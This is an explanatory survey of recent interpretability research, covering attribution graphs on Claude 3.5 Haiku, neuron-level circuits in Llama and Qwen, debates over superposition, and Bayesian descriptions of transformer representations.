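An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that produced one output and their estimated effects on one another. Anthropic published the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The second paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

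A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons and process each token separately. The researchers first train a replacement model that keeps the attention layers but swaps the neurons for the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, so its features replace the layer's computation instead of only describing the result. Each feature can also contribute directly to all later MLP layers. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

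Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement built with their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model. On tokens that the original model predicted correctly but without much confidence, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's only half of the time. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply exactly what the features fail to reconstruct, and fix the attention patterns to those of the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

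Fixing the attention patterns also makes the effects between features easy to calculate, because the total input to a feature is now a sum over earlier nodes:

input to feature t = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + … + aₙwₙₜ

Here a₁ is the activation of the first node, and w₁ₜ is the strength of its connection to feature t on this prompt. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. In an invented example, a feature for saying "Austin" might receive 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from a Texas feature, 2 × 0.5 = 1 from a feature for saying the name of a capital, and 0.6 from an error node. The Texas feature would then account for 60% of its input, and the 15% from the error node would be unexplained.

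Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune the nodes and arrows that influence the output least. The default settings typically leave a tenth of the nodes and reduce the amount of behaviour explained by 20%. The table shows this trade-off for one prompt about an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

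| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are larger than this, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. At ten seconds per arrow, reading 20,000 of them would take about 56 hours. The researchers therefore sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles, such as all the features about Texas. They tried to automate this step but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed.

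The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so at the average rate about 2,350 features would be active, or less than 0.01% of the 30 million. Typical pruning would leave about 235, and the published diagram shows the important ones in a few groups.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the finished diagram, the Dallas features promote the Texas features, while the word "capital" promotes features for saying the name of a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at once.

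The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing groups of features in Haiku. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

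The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes the results more convincing. But some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because their technique fixes the values in the layers where they intervene. Only the effects on later layers and on the output test the graph. The researchers also changed many features at once and usually reported the choice of layers that had the largest effect.

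Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly by removing individual features. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. They also made the same changes to both the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for identifying the broad steps behind an answer than for making exact predictions.

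### Answers the graphs don't explain

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which they chose themselves. They published some of these successes and stress that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One common reason the graphs fail is that they take the attention patterns as given. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

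Error nodes can also hide the explanation. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

Finally, an answer can depend on a feature that is inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer about someone, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph normally includes only active features. The researchers found the relevant inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without this comparison, they would have had to consider almost 30 million inactive features. Inactive variables are easier to handle in QMR-DT, where the absence of a symptom counts as evidence like any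 other finding.

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats a full breakdown of networks into components as its main goal. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted over the previous year towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

### The same circuit in neurons

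A transcoder takes a lot of computing power to train and leaves errors that nobody can interpret. Neurons have neither problem, because they are part of the original model. The usual objection to neurons is that each answer would involve too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

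Their main task was grammatical agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find the important neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by how much a small change in the neuron would affect the model's preference. They calculated that effect using a simplified version of the model in which the effects are linear.

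They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions, set all the others to their average values and measured faithfulness:

faithfulness = (preference with the chosen neurons − baseline) / (preference of the full model − baseline)

The baseline is the preference when every neuron has its average value. If the baseline is 0, the full model's preference for the correct verb is 4, and the chosen neurons alone give 3.8, then the faithfulness is 0.95.

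About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and around 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. Conversely, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages removed almost all of the preference. Circuits made of SAE features were about the same size. Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient, partly because they measured the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring there made the circuits about 100 times larger.

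However, the small number of neurons partly reflects how narrow the question is. The sentences follow a few fixed patterns, so the average activations already contain most of the information the model needs, such as that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons only need to determine which of two forms the verb takes. The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

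They also repeated the Dallas example on a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. An automatic search found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching the ones in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin". The match is less surprising because the researchers already knew the categories when they picked the neurons, and they left the other 234 out of the diagram.

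The interventions are stronger evidence. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. The researchers also changed the strength of one neuron from the group for saying a capital, using 50 similar questions. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups and labels the neurons automatically. For the Dallas question it produced at least 45 groups, many of which hardly affected the output and had labels about other states. A plausible label didn't show whether a group mattered. Steering the "capital city first token" group made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4%, but steering the "western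 state capitals" group left "Austin" at 96.5%.

Arora, Wu and their coauthors work at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and two of them are also at Stanford University. Transluce had already published automatic descriptions of Llama's neurons, so it had some stake in neurons being useful.

### The case for reading neurons directly

A small circuit is of little use if nobody can tell what its neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable and that superposition, the main reason for using feature dictionaries instead of neurons, was a misreading of the evidence.

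Cammarata helped produce the evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

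Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons to ordinary faults in the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things, as superposition would predict.

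Cammarata reports preliminary audits of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of one neuron. About 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. By contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

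The 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata believes that neurons often start by detecting one pattern and then extend to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs, where someone who had watched it train would see one that had expanded. Counting poles separately also gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons, since a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative has two clean poles. Cammarata warns that the percentage also depends on how many weak activations are included, and treats it as a rough guide.

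Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons in each MLP layer into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, they kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

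They then traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later neurons use its output, and sorted its uses into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
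- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- A language model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because a vague description can be enough to rule out random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the label "American places" would also do well. The second test is more convincing, because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. But it covers only strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations have most of the influence, and accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

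Both works come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, and Cammarata is an author of both, so they are not independent of each other. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in showing that networks are readable. However, Cammarata is rejecting a view that Cammarata helped establish.

The third piece of evidence comes from Anthropic, which did much to popularise feature dictionaries and has no obvious reason to prefer neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to say "John". The neuron would look confusing to someone who saw only the texts that activate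 it.

A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This does not mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once.

The result also depends on the J-lens, the tool they used to read concepts from a neuron's output. It estimates how a change inside the network would affect the final output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of these positions are very noisy and distort the average. If the J-lens misses a neuron's second concept, the neuron will seem simpler than it is.

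Shone and Dunlap found that individual facts usually depend on many neurons, so changing only a few rarely makes the model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so people can still understand them, but have to read many. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also use neurons to help auditors find hidden behaviours.

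### A smaller share, but more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November 2026, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

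Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The same pattern appeared in all four dense families:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
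| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

By these figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, almost as many as PHIL has clusters. Even with the falling share, reading the 286,000 neurons it needs for a single token would take about 2.4 working years at one minute per neuron.

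This is consistent with the finding that 200 neurons were enough for grammatical agreement. Those 200 had to account only for why the model preferred one form of a verb, while the other neurons kept their average values. The 286,000 have to preserve almost all of the model's information about the next token, while all the others are set to zero. The number of neurons needed therefore depends on what we want explained. Explaining why the model output "Austin" instead of "Sacramento" could require far fewer neurons than explaining how it produced the whole probability distribution.

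The number of neurons needed may also rise partly because the fixed limit of 2.9% is stricter for larger models. They usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute increase. For example, the limit allows an increase of 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.

The replication also qualifies the Goodfire result. Besides the experts selected for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If its neurons are counted, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When the selection is made from all the active neurons, including the shared expert's, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the limit.

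Neurons in experts may also look more selective than they are, because the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts, called the router, has already sorted the tokens. If the router sent only the words "jobs" and "careers" to one expert, every neuron there would seem to be about employment. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post doesn't include this check for the model Goodfire studied, and says the result might differ there because that model's router depends less on which token it receives.

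The post's title overstates its evidence. We can't tell from the number of neurons a model needs whether each one has an understandable job, and inneratom-ai had not yet published a planned test of Cammarata's 90% figure. Even if most of a network's neurons were readable, it could use too many of them for anyone to read.

### From one answer to all the others

All these results also depend on which texts the researchers used. This is the main objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post about Goodfire's work (testingthewaters, 2026). A major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text may not be very informative. The post suggests testing on gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts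 meant to bypass a model's safeguards). It also proposes that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

The post reports no experiments, but Haiku's response to the scrambled request for malicious software supports the post's concern, since the features accounted for almost nothing on the scrambled words. Neurons don't leave reconstruction errors, but their descriptions could still fail on unusual text. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* sets two requirements for a good basic unit: it must describe the model's activity accurately and be stable across texts. The paper finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both requirements, and proposes a third kind of unit.

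Even on ordinary text, an explanation of one answer may not apply to a similar one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature for saying "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A reader who had studied one of these prompts might therefore see mostly unfamiliar features in the next.

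The connections can change between prompts too, because they depend on the attention patterns. In the invented example, the Texas feature connected to the feature for saying "Austin" with strength 0.8. On another prompt, the model might not move information from one to the other, so the strength would be zero. In PHIL, by contrast, the link between a cluster and a word has the same weight in every search.

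Researchers can calculate the part of a connection that doesn't depend on the prompt, but the result includes accidental connections between overlapping features, even ones that are never active together. For one feature that makes the model say the name of a game, many of the strongest connections were to unrelated concepts. The results made more sense when Ameisen and colleagues gave more weight to connections between features that are often active together. However, this correction can miss a feature that always prevents another from becoming active, because the two never appear together.

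Addition is an unusual case in which researchers could check every input. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two numbers below 100, which gives only 10,000 possible pairs. For 36 + 59, it estimates the approximate size of the answer and separately works out the last digit, then combines the two to get 95. Checking every pair also showed that some of their feature labels were wrong. One feature detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9, but from examples of ordinary text they had thought it represented sums ending in 5.

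But an explanation that fit one experiment failed on the next. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

Nobody can check every possible text in this way, so rare uses of a variable are easy to miss. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that is also, rarely, used for tornadoes. Someone could read many correct explanations involving Colorado and still miss the tornado use. If a mechanism matters for one prompt in a million, even perfect explanations of 1,000 random prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

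## Can a network be described as performing Bayesian inference?

If a network's answer depends on too many neurons for anyone to examine, it may help to describe what the network has inferred from its input and how new evidence changes that inference, rather than what each part does.

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that we can explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem it solves and what a good solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the parts that carry them out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59, the computational description is that it adds two numbers. The algorithmic description is that it finds the approximate size of the sum and its last digit separately. The implementation description covers the neurons and weights that carry out these steps.

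Bayes' rule belongs to the computational level, meaning that it determines the best prediction from given assumptions and evidence, but not how to calculate it. So a network can consist entirely of neurons and still perform Bayesian inference. But good Bayesian predictions reveal little about the network's mechanism, because many different mechanisms could produce them.

### Tracking a hidden state

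To check a Bayesian description against a network's activations, researchers need data whose latent variables they know. They often use a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and produces a visible token at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit.

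Suppose we start reading somewhere in the middle, so each of the three steps is equally likely to come next, and we see a 1. The fixed 0 can't have produced it, the fixed 1 would always produce it, and the random step would produce it half the time. Multiplying these likelihoods by the prior of 1/3 gives 0, 1/3 and 1/6. Dividing by their total, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 that the 1 came from the fixed 1 and 1/3 that it came from the random step. The next step is therefore the random step with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. The table shows the results for several strings.

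| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 1, 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Each row is a posterior over the hidden states, which this literature calls a belief state. The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit, but if that digit is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Keeping track of the whole posterior can therefore improve a network's later predictions, even if the network only has to predict one token at a time.

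For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A posterior over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The posteriors for all possible inputs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller sizes. The researchers then looked for a linear map from the network's activations, a, to the posterior, b:

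b ≈ Wa + c

Here W is a table of weights and c is a constant. The map reproduced the fractal from the 64 activations in the network's last layer, although the network had received only tokens as input.

The fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting method. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern emerged gradually during training. The fit collapsed when the researchers randomly reassigned the posteriors to different inputs.

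The researchers also tested a process with 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations of these posteriors closely matched the distances between the posteriors themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept information that it didn't need to predict the next token. No single layer contained the whole pattern, which appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

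These results show that the posterior is present in the activations, but they don't show how the network calculates it. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network has a circuit for Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention builds the pattern by moving information between positions in the text.

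The hidden states also aren't unique, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same data. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent the smallest one.

### Comparing predictions with the exact answer

Another way to test the Bayesian description is to compare a network's predictions with posteriors that researchers can calculate exactly. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested small transformers on sequences that each used a new secret code, matching 20 symbols one-to-one with 20 others. After a network has seen 16 pairs, four symbols remain, so the correct prediction gives each a probability of 25%, an uncertainty of 2 bits. There are about 2.4 billion billion possible codes, so the network couldn't have memorised them.

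On average, the network's uncertainty was within 0.003 bits of the correct value. For hidden Markov models with five states, the error was below 0.0001 bits on sequences of the training length and about 0.03 bits on sequences 2.5 times as long. A network of the same size without attention was off by about 0.4 bits.

The follow-up, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), is less encouraging. In these tasks, the network must also infer which kind of rule produced the data. For example, a rule for the numbers 0 to 15 might add a fixed amount to each, starting again at 0 after 15, or match the numbers at random. The first pair fits both kinds of rule equally well. If the second pair fits the same shift, it is 15 times more likely under the shift rule, which raises the probability of a shift from 50% to 94%.

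Another kind of rule swaps numbers in pairs, so if 3 becomes 9, then 9 becomes 3. The researchers trained networks with either ordinary numbers or symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence. In the shift task, each sequence began with a key to the symbols. The table shows the average error in the network's uncertainty.

| Rule to recognise | Ordinary numbers | Symbols that change meaning |
|---|---|---|
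| Add a fixed amount | 0.12 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Swap in pairs | 0.011 bits | 0.009 bits |

The network learned the shift task almost perfectly when the symbols were arbitrary but always meant the same thing. It failed when their meanings changed, although the correct posterior is the same whatever the symbols look like. Making the network 112 times larger only reduced the error to 1.17 bits. When the rule both multiplied and added, the networks failed even with ordinary numbers. A network can therefore perform Bayesian inference on one task but not on a very similar one, so each task needs its own test.

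Dalal and colleagues also tried the swapping task on five commercial language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The models' predictions became more certain as evidence accumulated, but their errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits. Dalal and colleagues told the models in the prompt that the rule was one-to-one, but not that half of the rules swapped numbers in pairs. The models may have started from a different prior as a result, which may explain part of the error.

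### How close the tests come to ordinary language

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for posteriors in six open language models not trained for this purpose. They gave the models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to work out the process from the string itself, and their predictions stopped improving after about 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear maps recovered the posterior from the activations, and the best R² for each combination of language model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99.

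The researchers also changed the activations at the last ten letters to represent a different posterior. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new posterior, but inserting random posteriors didn't have this effect. This is better evidence than the linear maps alone because it suggests that the models use the information. But the researchers can't rule out that the effect came only from the part of the posterior that determines the next letter.

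The high R² values are also less impressive than they look. For most of the processes, the maps did surprisingly well even on strings in which each letter depended only on the one before, or on nothing. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most closely studied model, predictions were typically about as good as those of a method that uses only the last three to five letters.

*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) tested whether larger pretrained models show patterns that accompanied exact inference in small ones. In the Mistral family, activations still varied with uncertainty in an orderly way, but attention didn't reliably narrow from layer to layer as it had in the small networks. The paper treats Mistral as a boundary case instead of a counterexample, which makes it hard to say what result would count against the theory.

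*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) comes closest to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a language model write text while steering it along one of eight unrelated feature directions. At each token, there was a 95% chance of keeping the same direction and a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Because the active direction was a latent variable with known rules, Jerpelea could calculate its exact posterior at every token.

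A new model with 110 million parameters then learned from this text alone. A linear map recovered the posterior from its activations with an R² of 0.49. The map's top prediction for the active direction was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew all the rules. But the R² was still 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the score therefore came from learning how each direction affects the words, and only a little from learning which direction tends to follow which.

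None of these experiments tests exact inference on text that people wrote, because nobody knows the true latent variables behind such text. Agarwal and colleagues note that natural language therefore provides no correct posterior for comparison.

### What a belief state lets someone ask

Muehlhauser noted that people can query a Bayesian network for the probability it assigns to X. A linear map lets them do something similar with a neural network, but only if they have already chosen X and have labeled examples to fit the map. A sparse autoencoder might reveal a variable that nobody thought to look for, which a linear map won't do.

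The size of a full posterior is a further problem. With twenty yes-or-no variables, it needs a probability for each of more than a million combinations, while a layer of a language model usually has only a few thousand activations. Shai and colleagues accept that for language, networks could store such a posterior only in compressed form, and they don't know what information the compression would keep.

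Networks might avoid much of this problem by treating variables separately. According to Jerpelea, Shai's group found in a 2026 follow-up that small transformers trained on several hidden processes at once stored a posterior for each process in its own set of directions. Twenty independent yes-or-no variables would then need only 20 probabilities. But separate probabilities leave out how variables depend on one another, as in the example of "grey" and its two clusters.

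### Probabilities on the weights

Bayesian inference can also apply to a network's weights. Ordinary training finds one value for each weight, whereas a Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from it. Suppose three of these networks give a patient a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of having a disease. The average is 60%, and the wide spread shows the doctor that the training data leave this prediction uncertain. An ordinary network might also have given 60%, but without a spread to show that uncertainty.

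A Bayesian neural network uses a distribution over its weights to estimate uncertainty, which helps in deciding when to trust a prediction but doesn't make the network easier to interpret. If each of a million weights has a mean and a spread, there are two million numbers, none of which has a labelled meaning. The neurons in a layer are also interchangeable, like the two groups of crabs in Pearson's mixture. If two neurons swap places and keep their connections, the network makes the same predictions, so averaging a neuron's weights over the distribution may mix several different roles.

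Singular learning theory uses probabilities on weights for a different purpose, which is to study how tightly the training data constrain a network. Its main measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. As Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, it describes how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as we allow less error:

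size of the acceptable region ∝ (allowed error)^λ

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, measured from their trained values. If the error is u² + v², the acceptable region is a disc, and allowing 100 times less error makes its area 100 times smaller, so λ is 1. If the error is (u + v)², raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the error. The acceptable region is then a long strip, and allowing 100 times less error makes it only 10 times narrower, so λ is 1/2. A low λ means that many changes to the weights have little effect on the error.

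### How components respond to the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues use the same theory to find out what parts of a network do. In *Structural Inference* (2025), they define a component's susceptibility, which measures how it would respond if a certain kind of text became slightly more common in the data. They don't need to retrain the network to estimate it. Instead, they sample many slightly different weights for the component and compare the network's loss on one token with its average loss on all text:

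susceptibility = −covariance(change in average loss, change in token's loss − change in average loss)

Suppose two altered versions of an attention head raise the average loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and raise the loss on the token "Art" after "Prior" by 0.2 and 0.6. The loss on "Art" therefore rises by 0.1 and 0.3 more than the average loss. The covariance between these differences and the increases in average loss is 0.01, and the susceptibility is its negative, −0.01. Altering the head harms the prediction of "Art" more than predictions in general, so the head probably helps to predict "Art". A positive susceptibility suggests that the head suppresses the token.

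Baker and colleagues calculated these values for all 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters, then looked for the main patterns in the results. The largest pattern, which accounted for over 95% of the variance in each layer, reflected where words begin and end. The second separated the five heads of the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, from the other heads. Earlier experiments had found this circuit by removing heads, so the agreement supports the method. This second pattern appeared in all four training runs they examined, although it accounted for less than 2% of the variance in either layer.

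In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied susceptibilities to a model with 14 million parameters and found 510 interpretable groups of tokens, including groups for grammar, code and mathematical notation. Half of the groups matched features from sparse autoencoders. This makes it less likely that those patterns are artifacts of either method, but the unmatched half still needs an explanation.

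It is less clear that the approach works in larger models. Baker and colleagues expected no major obstacles, but warned that little was known about how the sampling settings affect the results. Ji and colleagues found a serious problem with the usual sampling method in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. Settings strict enough to prevent this made the results depend almost entirely on the assumed prior.

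Ji and colleagues therefore used only samples that preserved the predictions, and compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit they had found separately through interventions. They measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to changes in each component's weights. Changes in this sensitivity between consecutive training stages had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's effect on bracket matching. However, much of the correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so this measure alone is a poor way to find the components responsible for a skill.

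### Choosing a level of detail

Susceptibilities describe attention heads, while belief states describe variables that may involve a whole layer. Neither method determines which level of detail is right. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes addressing this with renormalisation, a method from physics. Physicists use it to replace fine details with coarser variables step by step, while checking which details still affect what they want to predict. A description of a gas, for instance, can use temperature and pressure and leave out individual molecules.

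For neural networks, one such step might undo feature splitting, for example by merging features for Einstein, Turing and other scientists into one. Researchers lack a way to know when the omitted details are safe to ignore, and Greenspan and colleagues hope to provide that guarantee.

We could give a guarantee of this kind for the spam filter. Suppose we replace each word's coefficient with the average for its group, and no coefficient differs from that average by more than 0.05. For an email of 200 words, the new score can differ from the original by at most 200 × 0.05 = 10. If the score is more than 10 above the threshold, the simpler description will certainly classify the email the same way as the original filter. A group with both "miracle pill" and "prescription" would probably fail the condition, so we would know to split it.

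In a deep network, a small error in one layer can grow in the next, so a guarantee would be much harder to get. Greenspan and colleagues present a research agenda and don't yet have such a method. In physics, it is usually clear which parts are close together and can be merged, but networks have no obvious equivalent of distance. The researchers warn that a method based on the wrong idea of closeness could produce descriptions too cryptic to be useful.

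## Can a large model be built to be readable?

Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and susceptibilities all analyse a network after training. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when decisions have serious consequences, people should use models that are interpretable from the start, because explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

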